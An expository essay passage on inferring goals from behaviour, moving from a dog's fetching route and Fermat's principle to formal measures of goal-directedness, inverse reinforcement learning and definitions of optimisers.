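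Pennings and the mathematician Roland Minton tested this prediction in *Optimal Fetching* (2007). Elvis could sprint at 6.39 metres per second, but on that July afternoon he chased the ball at 3.02 and swam at 0.73. The chasing and swimming speeds gave a predicted switch at $2.56x$, or 10.24 metres for throws made 4 metres from shore. Over nine throws, Elvis swam directly to the nearer balls and used the beach for the further ones, as predicted, but he switched between 14 and 15 metres. On three throws he swam when the beach would have been quicker. Minton and Pennings concluded that Elvis knows the switch "qualitatively, but not quantitatively".

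This error loses far more time than the one on the beach. At 14.5 metres the direct swim takes about 19.9 seconds and the beach route 15.4. A reader commenting on *Optimal Fetching* suggested that Elvis might lose time changing between swimming and running, or might simply like swimming. Either could repair the model. For example, adding 4.4 seconds for getting out of the water and back in would move the predicted switch to 14.5 metres. The fixed rule "swim if the ball lands within about 14 metres, otherwise use the beach" fits the nine throws just as well, without any objective. The experiment is evidence against the closing-speed rule as a complete account of Elvis's behaviour, but nine throws with one dog can't show that he plans his route.

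### Light and word counts

Dogs may well plan sometimes. Light doesn't, yet the same mathematics describes it, and Nautilus' *To Save Drowning People, Ask Yourself "What Would Light Do?"* puts Elvis's route next to that of a light ray. Light travels more slowly in water than in air. When it passes from a lamp to a point under water, it bends at the surface, and the bent path takes less time than any path close to it. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles between the ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the speeds on either side, least time requires

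$$\frac{\sin\theta_1}{v_1}=\frac{\sin\theta_2}{v_2}$$

Elvis's formula is the special case in which the first leg runs along the boundary, so that $\sin\theta_1=1$.

Physicists call this Fermat's principle, and it follows from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, as *The eureka fallacy of optimization* notes. Light is a wave that spreads out along all routes at once. Near the quickest route, a small change of path makes almost no difference to the travel time, so waves from neighbouring paths arrive in step and add up. Elsewhere their arrival times differ and they cancel. The principle therefore holds because of the same flat minimum that made Elvis hard to test. But travel time is just as flat around a maximum, so a suitably curved mirror will reflect light along a path that takes longer than its neighbours, which a model that assumes light minimises travel time would fail to predict.

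Word counts are a less clear case, because people do have goals when they speak. In a long text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued in 1949 that this pattern, now called *Zipf's law*, comes from people using language efficiently, and in 1953 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot turned the argument into equations.

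In a simplified version, any string of 26 letters can be a word, and the commonest words get the shortest strings. There are 26 one-letter words, 676 two-letter words and 17,576 three-letter words, so each extra letter multiplies a word's rank by about 26. A text carries the most information per character if each of 27 characters, the letters and the space, is equally likely at every position. Each extra letter then divides a word's frequency by 27. Since rank rises by a factor of 26 while frequency falls by a factor of 27, frequency is very nearly proportional to 1 divided by rank. (As the psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957, a monkey hitting keys at random would produce the same pattern.)

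In 1955 Herbert Simon derived Zipf's law without assuming any efficiency. His model builds a text one word at a time. With a small probability $\alpha$ the next word is new, and otherwise it repeats a word picked at random from the text so far. A word that has occurred ten times is therefore ten times as likely to come next as one that has occurred once. A word's frequency ends up proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{\,1-\alpha}$, which is close to Zipf's law when new words are rare.

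Mandelbrot and Simon argued over this in six comment articles in one journal. Word frequencies alone could not settle the argument, because both men had built their models to produce them. Word lengths help a little more, because common words tend to be short, as they should be if speakers save effort, and Simon's model doesn't explain that. But *The eureka fallacy of optimization* points out that the link between length and frequency is fairly weak while Zipf's law is very accurate, and infers that some blind statistical process must also be at work. That seems the most reasonable reading, and it means that speakers may save effort without that being the cause of Zipf's law.

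### Friedman's defence of as-if models

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument that a model need not describe how a system produces its behaviour. He held that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. One of his examples is the hypothesis that leaves grow on a tree as if each one sought as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed and could move at once to any free position. This correctly predicts denser leaves on the sunny side, and people accept it even though leaves can't think. Likewise, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them instantly. Friedman was confident in that description because a player who couldn't somehow get the same results would not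 be an expert, whether or not he does the sums.

Friedman then applied the argument to firms. Economists assume that firms maximise their expected returns, although managers seldom do the calculations this would require. He argued that managers might act from habit or even by chance, but that firms that happen to come close to maximising returns will prosper and grow, while the others will lose money. The assumption will therefore describe the surviving firms well.

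The economist Paul Samuelson (1963) objected that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, so a theory with a false assumption has at least one false consequence. Friedman can reply that he only asked for accuracy within the theory's intended range. An economist who wants to predict how a tax will affect prices can use a theory that is wrong about what managers think.

The restriction itself is harder to defend. In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, Daniel Hausman (1992) imagines someone who buys a used car after a road test and refuses to let a mechanic open the bonnet because only performance matters. But a road test covers only a few conditions, and the buyer cares how the car will perform in others. The throws from the water's edge were a similarly limited test. Both accounts of Elvis correctly predicted his behaviour there, but their predictions differed once he started in the lake.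 If we had known which rule the dog follows, we could have predicted where the as-if description would fail.

The economist Sidney Winter (1964) pointed out another gap in the argument about firms. A firm that maximises its returns by chance this year need not do so next year, so growth won't favour maximisers unless firms keep making decisions in the same way. Firms also only need to do better than their actual competitors to survive, and those competitors may all be far from the maximum.

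Friedman's argument gives a reason to use an as-if model where it has done well, but little reason to trust it anywhere else.

### Objectives made to fit

Friedman's test only works if a prediction can fail. Critics of optimisation models say it often can't, because the modeller is free to change the objective or constraints after seeing the behaviour.

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that evolutionary biologists treated each trait as the best solution to some problem, and that when one such story failed they looked for another instead of asking whether the trait was an adaptation at all. Spandrels are the tapering triangles between the arches that hold up a dome. In San Marco in Venice, their mosaics fit the space so well that a visitor might think the building had been designed around them, but the spandrels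 are there only because round arches leave gaps.

The prediction for Elvis depends heavily on the speeds put into the formula. The speeds that Pennings measured in 2003 give an entry point at $0.144x$, while those from the July afternoon give $0.249x$. The observed average, $0.167x$, lies between them. Somebody who chose the speeds after seeing the data could have reported a perfect fit by making the running speed 6.1 times the swimming speed. Pennings took his speeds from separate timings, so his approximate match is better evidence for the model than a perfect fit obtained that way.

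Changing the objective gives even more freedom. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* includes an invented argument about why its author agreed to mentor a young academic at another university. He didn't do it for favours, a better CV or his reputation, so the imaginary opponent proposes that he was following a norm that had evolved to keep people's commitments in balance. The opponent still explains the behaviour by optimisation, but now attributes it to years of cultural evolution that no one has observed instead of one person's decision.

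But a new objective can also be an improvement. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, since only those could break the rule, but most people turn the A and the 2. Chater and Oaksford argue in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior* that rational analysis leads to a radical reinterpretation of such results. In their model, people try to learn as much as possible about whether the rule holds. If the things the rule mentions are rare, as they usually are in daily life, people learn more by turning the 2 than the 7. Similarly, to check whether ravens are black, it makes more sense to look at some black birds than at everything that isn't black. The model does change the objective after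 the results are known, but it also adds a claim about rarity, which experimenters can test by making vowels and even numbers more or less common and seeing whether people's choices change.

An objective can fit a system's behaviour well and still be the wrong one. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. The two would behave alike in some respects, since both warm up when connected to electricity. But the scientist would not understand why the bulb has a thin wire in a glass container, because those parts are there to produce light.

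Elber-Dorozko criticises the practice of training a neural network on a task and treating it as a model of how the brain does that task. One network trained to classify objects in pictures predicted 48.5% of the variation in the activity of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains, although it was not trained on neural data. Its builders explained that evolution and development had optimised the brain for similar tasks. That is plausible for recognising objects, but nothing adapted the brain for chess, and Elber-Dorozko expects a network optimised for chess to be a poor guide to how people play it.

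In psychology the dispute has centred on Bayesian models, which treat a person as starting with a probability for each possible state of the world and updating it correctly on the evidence. The modeller has to supply the starting probabilities, the link between states and evidence, and usually an objective. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that with so much to adjust, these models could fit almost any result. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that year that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use the models and had not compared the approach with any specific alternative. The second point is fair, since the alternatives have adjustable parts too, but it doesn't make any particular Bayesian model less flexible.

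Anderson's better answer is to measure the inputs separately. He treats optimality as a hypothesis to be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. He doesn't claim that evolution guarantees optimal behaviour, since evolution often does not optimise. His assumptions are mostly about the environment, so other people can check them without looking at the behaviour he wants to explain. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most rational analyses lack hard evidence about the environment and mostly reconstruct known results.

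Memory is the main exception. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler counted how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines, treating each appearance as a demand on the reader's memory. The pattern resembled the one the memory model had assumed, but the counts were too small for exact predictions. In 2023 Anderson and colleagues used large collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments to revise the model to fit the environment rather than the memory results. They then made precise predictions for new experiments.

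Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends optimality claims in another way. Many Bayesian modellers have responded to their critics by dropping the claim that people are optimal and setting the model's parameters from behavioural data, which makes it in effect a predictive model in Bayesian vocabulary. Fleig-Goldstein thinks this gives up something useful, because the mismatch between optimal and actual behaviour is evidence. Researchers studying gravity calculated how the planets would move under idealised conditions, then used the remaining discrepancies to find what they had left out. A psychologist can similarly assume that people make the best use of limited mental resources, look for systematic departures from the predicted behaviour, and infer a limit that would explain them. The next model includes that limit and will still have discrepancies, but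 smaller ones.

Adding such a limit could, on its own, be the adjustment that Gould and Lewontin complained about, since some limit will explain any mismatch. Their complaint does not apply if there is separate evidence for the limit. Cvetomir Dimov, Anderson and Shawn Betts (2024) measured how precisely people could move in simple tasks. From those measurements, they predicted differences in how the same people played a fast video game, assuming that each person played as well as their precision allowed. Elvis's late switch to the beach would need the same kind of test. Timing him could show whether he really loses four seconds scrambling out of the lake and getting back in.

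## Comparing the two descriptions on the same behaviour

Elvis's nine throws from the water could not distinguish a repaired minimum-time model from the rule "swim if the ball lands within about 14 metres, otherwise use the beach". To choose between the two descriptions, an observer has to score both on the same record and penalise each for its flexibility. Without that penalty the comparison means little, because a large enough set of rules or goals will contain one that matches any record.

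Orseau and colleagues use probabilities to penalise flexibility. The observer lists the candidate rules, gives each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and takes the weighted average, called a *mixture*, of the probabilities that the rules assign to what the system did. A longer list leaves less weight for each rule, so the penalty applies from the start. The observer then builds a second mixture from goals and compares the two.

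### The two likelihoods

The system in their experiments is a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. At each step it moves up, down, left or right.

A rule may depend on the triangle's last move and on the cell ahead, which can be empty or hold a wall or one of the balloons. That makes $4\times6=24$ contexts. In each context a rule gives a probability to each of the four moves, and the observer starts by treating every possible set of four probabilities as equally likely. If the triangle met context $c$ on $n_c$ occasions and made move $a$ on $n_{c,a}$ of them, the average probability of the whole path under the rules is

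$$M_d=\prod_c\frac{3!\,\prod_a n_{c,a}!}{(n_c+3)!}$$

A goal is to reach one of the balloons. For every cell, the observer works out which moves begin a shortest route to that balloon. The agent picks one of these best moves with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$, and the observer treats every error rate $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose that the path has $T$ moves, that $k$ of them were best, and that $b_t$ moves would have been best at step $t$. The probability of the path under goal $u$ is then

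$$\pi_u=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}\;\prod_{\text{best moves}}\frac{1}{b_t}\;\prod_{\text{other moves}}\frac{1}{4-b_t}$$

With four equally weighted goals, the goal mixture is $M_g=\tfrac14\sum_u\pi_u$. The observer gives "device" and "agent" a probability of one half each before seeing the path, and Bayes' rule turns the two averages into a verdict:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

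### Ten steps by hand

A simplified case shows how the formulas work. The rules have only one context, so they ignore the surroundings and the last move, and the triangle takes ten steps right to a balloon straight ahead.

Under the rules, the observer has to learn from the record which of four moves the triangle prefers. The first step right gets a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and the tenth 10/13. The product is $3!\,10!/13!=1/286$. Under the goal of reaching that balloon, the observer only has to learn how reliable the triangle is, so the probabilities run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11. This goal has a quarter of the weight, which makes 1/44. (The other three goals add almost nothing.) The probability of an agent is therefore

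$$\frac{1/44}{1/44+1/286}\approx 87\%$$

In another case, the balloon is five cells to the right and five cells up, and the triangle takes five steps right and then five up. The rules give this path a probability of $3!\,5!\,5!/13!=1/72{,}072$ because, without any contexts, they treat the turn as random. Under the goal, "right" and "up" are equally good for the first five steps, which divides the probability by $2^5=32$, and after that only "up" is best. The goal therefore gives the path a probability of $1/(4\cdot11\cdot32)=1/1{,}408$, and the probability of an agent rises to 98%.

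A staircase to the same balloon, alternating right and up, is just as short, but two moves tie for best on nine of its ten steps. The agent in this model breaks ties at random, which doesn't usually produce a regular staircase, so the path's probability under the goal is only $1/22{,}528$ and the verdict falls to 76%.

### Paths through the grid

Orseau and colleagues ran the full version, with all 24 contexts, on a few paths. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each whole path, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

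| Path | Rules | Goals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Changes its target midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, 92% |

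(The probability they report for the wall-follower implies a gap of about 17 rather than 25, but it's a device by a wide margin either way.)

The blue balloon is the most encouraging result. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the balloon is so hard to reach that the goal still predicts the path better than any rule for reacting to the cell ahead. Suboptimal behaviour therefore need not count against describing a system by its goal, as long as the rules predict that behaviour less well.

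On the random path, the observer is 92% sure of "device" only because the method assumes that one of its two mixtures is right. Guessing evenly among four moves would score $100\ln4\approx138.6$, which is better than both mixtures. An observer should therefore look at the two scores as well as the probability, and include even guessing as a third candidate.

The score of 30.3 for the path with a change of target depends on Orseau and colleagues' extra assumption that the agent can occasionally switch goals. With a single fixed goal, the same path scored 92.1, worse than under the rules, so the triangle would have been classified as a device.

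The verdicts also aren't about what produced the paths. The experimenter decides where the triangle goes, and a person with a purpose may well have chosen the circles' paths too.

### How the verdict depends on the observer

The hand-worked cases clearly show how much the observer contributes to the verdict. In the straight run, three changes unrelated to the triangle move the verdict far from the original 87%.

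| What the observer assumes | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| Four goals, even odds at the start | 87% |
| Only a 10% chance of an agent at the start | 42% |
| 100 possible goals, of which one fits | 21% |
| Half the rules' weight on four fixed rules of the form "always go right" | 15% |

The last row matters most. A puck sliding across ice towards a balloon would also take ten steps straight to it, and anyone who has seen a puck would consider that fixed rule among the first. Similarly, if the rules can depend on the previous move, and the move before the record began was "up", the figure for the staircase drops from 76% to 12%, because the rule "right after up, up after right" now describes it. The figure for the path with a single turn stays at 98%.

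More data reduces the effect of any fixed starting odds, but it doesn't help with a candidate that the observer left off the list, as the fixed-goal model and the change of target show.

In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues weight each rule and goal by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that expresses it. They warn that "everything may look like an agent" if the weights also penalise a device for its computing time but don't penalise an agent for its planning. They suggest doubling the length penalty for goals, using $2^{-2\ell}$. This may well give sensible verdicts, but the behaviour being described doesn't determine the factor of two. It is best to report the verdict with the lists of rules and goals and their weights, so that readers who would choose different ones can recalculate it.

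### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare goal-based predictions with chance instead of with a set of rules. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better the best model of an agent with a given utility function predicts the behaviour than a model that treats every action as equally likely.

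The measure first needs a model of what an imperfect agent would do. For each level of average utility that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision with action $a$ in state $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}$$

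At $\beta=0$ the policy is pure chance, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action ever more reliably. If $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The utility is $+1$ if the mouse gets the cheese and $-1$ if it doesn't, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also goes towards it 80% of the time, which requires $e^{2\beta}=4$, or $\beta=\ln2$. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$. Chance gives $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $0-(-0.69)=0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

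The unit is the *nat*, which measures information with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. A score of 0.69 nats means the mouse's choice was twice as probable under the goal as under chance, and 0.19 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. Scores add up over decisions, so a longer task can produce a higher score.

MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour, so it doesn't show which of the two descriptions is better. The thermostat, for example, would score close to the maximum for keeping the room near its setting, even though an observer could predict its behaviour just as well from a one-line rule that doesn't mention a goal.

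### Tests on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The reward is $+10$ for the goal square, $-10$ for a cliff square and $-1$ for any other.

In one experiment, the policies were optimal except for a share of random moves. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 nats to less than 0.01, and the highest score that a small neural network found by searching over utility functions on squares fell from 26.1 to about 0.09.

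In the other experiment, every policy was optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. It mostly falls because more policies do well when the goal is easier, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true one. So with two or more goal squares, the objective that best predicts the behaviour is different from the one that produced it.

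A faultless policy scored 37.8 for the true reward, but one with 10% random moves scored only 2.4. This surprisingly steep drop is probably due to the kind of mistakes the maximum entropy model assumes. In that model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas a policy that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume random mistakes of this kind, so they would probably have judged the same policy much more agent-like.

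MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of their score. Computing it requires running other policies in the environment, so a record of behaviour isn't enough. The computation may be infeasible for large systems. The score also depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, and if it leaves out what the system is optimising for, the score can be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ on the first move and so end up in different parts of the environment.

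In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use the example of a mouse seeking cheese to question which variables should define a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each extra condition gives a slightly different goal, and the mouse's recorded behaviour may fit all of them. Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement is as good as any pursuit. With two mice that react to each other, the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score only reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

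The premise is right, and MacDermott and colleagues accept much of it when they treat a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But the conclusion seems too strong. Once an observer has stated the variables, the utility functions and the model of mistakes, the score is a fact that anyone can check. It is relative to those choices, just as a speed is relative to a frame of reference.

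### Separating aim from ability

The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might want it only moderately, or it might want it a lot but have a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to distinguish these cases by measuring ability first. The researchers test each skill a task needs separately, then compare performance on the whole task with the performance they would expect if the system used those skills fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random, and a score above 1 means that the researchers misjudged the skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model stacking blocks would reach a height of 2 by random moves and 10 by using its skills fully. If it reaches 8, it scores $(8-2)/(10-2)=0.75$. A system with poor skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully. The method requires a task that can be split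 into skills, and it tests a goal that the researchers assigned rather than looking for an unknown one.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time, and compared its moves with the optimal ones. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the goal, rather than the look of a particular grid, determined the moves.

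The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Two descriptions fit those runs. In one, the model has a single goal and a habit of mistaking keys for something useful. In the other, it has two goals, of which the key is the weaker.

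### Rewards that fit any behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of recovering the objective from the behaviour when the environment is known. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) by characterising every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$ onwards, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. If the reward depends only on the state, $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

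$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out the reasoning for students. The reward for being in $s$ is the same whichever action follows, so only the value of the next state can favour one action over another.

The same behaviour can be optimal under many different rewards. Suppose a mouse lives on two squares, A and B, can go to either at each step, and always goes to B. Let the rewards for a step on each square be $r_A$ and $r_B$. Since the mouse's next square is always B, $V(B)=r_B+\gamma V(B)$ and $V(A)=r_A+\gamma V(B)$, so $V(B)-V(A)=r_B-r_A$. The behaviour is optimal whenever $r_B\ge r_A$. B may hold food, A may give electric shocks, or both rewards may be zero. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so it is consistent with any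 behaviour.

Researchers have dealt with this by adding a way to choose among rewards. Early methods picked the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir combined the behaviour with prior knowledge to get a probability for each reward, and the part of Orseau and colleagues' method that deals with goals works the same way. The observer supplies the criterion or the prior, which can't come from the behaviour alone.

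### Three readings of one policy

The argument so far has assumed that the system is at least roughly rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They split a policy into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all the system's biases. A pair fits if $p(R)$ is the observed policy. Even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could choose among very different pairs:

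- The person is rational and has reward $R$.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always doing the worst thing, and has reward $-R$.
- The person follows a fixed rule and has no reward at all.

Three descriptions fit a mouse that always walks to the cheese: it likes cheese, it hates cheese and gets every decision wrong, or it turns towards the smell without wanting anything. The rational reading can fit any policy, because the reward function $R$ may reward whatever the system does, as with the brick. MEG can't separate the mouse that likes cheese from the one that hates it, because the measure allows negative $\beta$, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 nats for wanting it.

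Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the odd readings. A very short program can compute the policy from any pair $(p,R)$ that fits, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each odd reading consists of the policy plus a few lines, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so it is about as simple as any pair can be. Turning $(p,R)$ into its anti-rational counterpart takes two minus signs. These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly, and they still hold if the measure of simplicity also counts computing time.

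They only conjecture the other half of the argument, that the reading people would accept is more complicated. Their reason is that a sensible account of a human being has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted has to include the sizes of these effects, and the bare policy doesn't. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, between cultures and sometimes within one conversation.

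This is compatible with the earlier result that "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of AlphaGo's network than its weights. If a goal and a planner make the shortest program for some behaviour, an observer who looks for the shortest program will find it and can use it to predict. But one can wrap the same program in a fixed rule with no reward, which adds almost nothing to its length. Choosing the shortest program therefore gives the observer a way to calculate the behaviour, but leaves open which part of the calculation is what the system wants. This is harmless for prediction under familiar conditions, but it matters to anyone who intends to act on the system's behalf, since the wrong reading could recommend the exact opposite of what the system wants.

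### Adding assumptions and changing the environment

One reply is to assume more about the planner, usually *noisy rationality*, under which people choose an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, much as in MEG. This rules out the anti-rational reading if $\beta$ must be positive. But it treats mistakes as noise, so it leads to wrong inferences about preferences when people repeat the same mistake. Somebody who plans every evening to go to bed early and never does will appear to prefer staying up. Some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences.

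Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable and can't come from observation alone. People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. On this argument, they can do so only because they share normative assumptions.

A second reply is to vary the environment. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that someone who sees optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics can recover the reward, except for its zero point and scale. For example, if a mouse is indifferent between a certain crumb and a gamble with a 30% chance of the cheese and a 70% chance of nothing, the crumb is worth 0.3 of the cheese to it. Offering the mouse a plain choice between crumb and cheese would not reveal this, however often the trial was repeated. However, the method works only if the system is optimal.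 The three readings above predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing a new one can't distinguish them. Arghal and colleagues add that the observer must be able to design the environments and the system must generalise perfectly to them. They think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how beliefs complicate matters further. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the tens. Her call is rational under either explanation, but the objectives are opposite. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's hand would help distinguish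 them, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting her play already relies on assumptions about people.

Knowing a system's objective is not always enough to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments to maximise the average of an outcome $Y$, which is 0 or 1. The system has learned exactly what each treatment does in ordinary patients, but it now meets patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Two models of the disease agree on everything in the ordinary data but differ for the new patients. One gives average outcomes of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, while the other gives 0.8 and 0.4. An observer who has seen only ordinary patients cannot tell which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment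 it will choose for the new ones.

They also derive a condition under which the observer can rule a choice out, and it is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of ordinary patients had that blood pressure, and that among them treatment 1 succeeded in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 50%. If the system's model matches these data, then whatever it predicts for the remaining 5%, it must predict that treatment 1 will do better for the new patients by at least $0.95\times0.8-0.95\times0.5-0.05=0.235$. An optimal system with such a model will therefore choose treatment 1.

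## Finding out whether the system itself optimises

A goal can predict a system's behaviour better than any rule does, even when nothing inside the system compares options. To find out whether a system itself optimises, an observer needs a definition of an optimiser and a test that the system could fail. Researchers use several definitions, most of which exclude a bottle cap and include a chess program that searches through moves. For many systems in between, such as bacteria, the answer depends on the definition.

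The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. Chemical changes on its receptors record how much sugar was around a few seconds earlier. When the sugar is increasing, the cell tumbles less often, so on average it drifts towards food. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), host Daniel Filan and guest John Wentworth discuss how biologists describe *E. coli* as making inferences and having goals, yet model it with equations for how its chemistry changes over time. Wentworth finds large models of this kind as hard to interpret as the inside of a neural network.

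### Four definitions and three systems

Under the loosest definition, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were missing or did something random. Filan objects in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that this would count a bottle cap as an optimiser, since far more water stays in the bottle with the cap on. A defender could reply that a cap is more simply described as a rigid object, so Filan adds the example of his liver, which is complicated. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it's hard to see how a liver could raise his income much further. Yet his liver doesn't seem to be optimising his bank balance.

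Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the definition also leaves out some real optimisers. Suppose a second chess program is ready to take over if the first one fails. Removing the first program wouldn't change who wins, but the first program still searches for its moves.

Filan wants a definition based on how a system works inside, so that someone could identify an optimiser without running it. Hubinger and colleagues use a criterion of this kind, which requires the system to search internally, guided by an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap does no such search. *E. coli* doesn't seem to either, since it compares the sugar level now with the level a moment ago but never compares two courses of action. A chess program that tries out continuations and scores the resulting positions clearly qualifies. The criterion is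 harder to apply to trained networks, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation by behaviour, but by what happens after a disturbance. He takes a whole physical system, including the thing that changes, and asks whether it moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate $x$:

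$$x\;\leftarrow\;x-0.001\times4x(x^2-2)$$

If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the following steps bring it back down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But if somebody overwrites this program's estimate with 30, the next estimate is about −78 and the program never gets back to 1.414.

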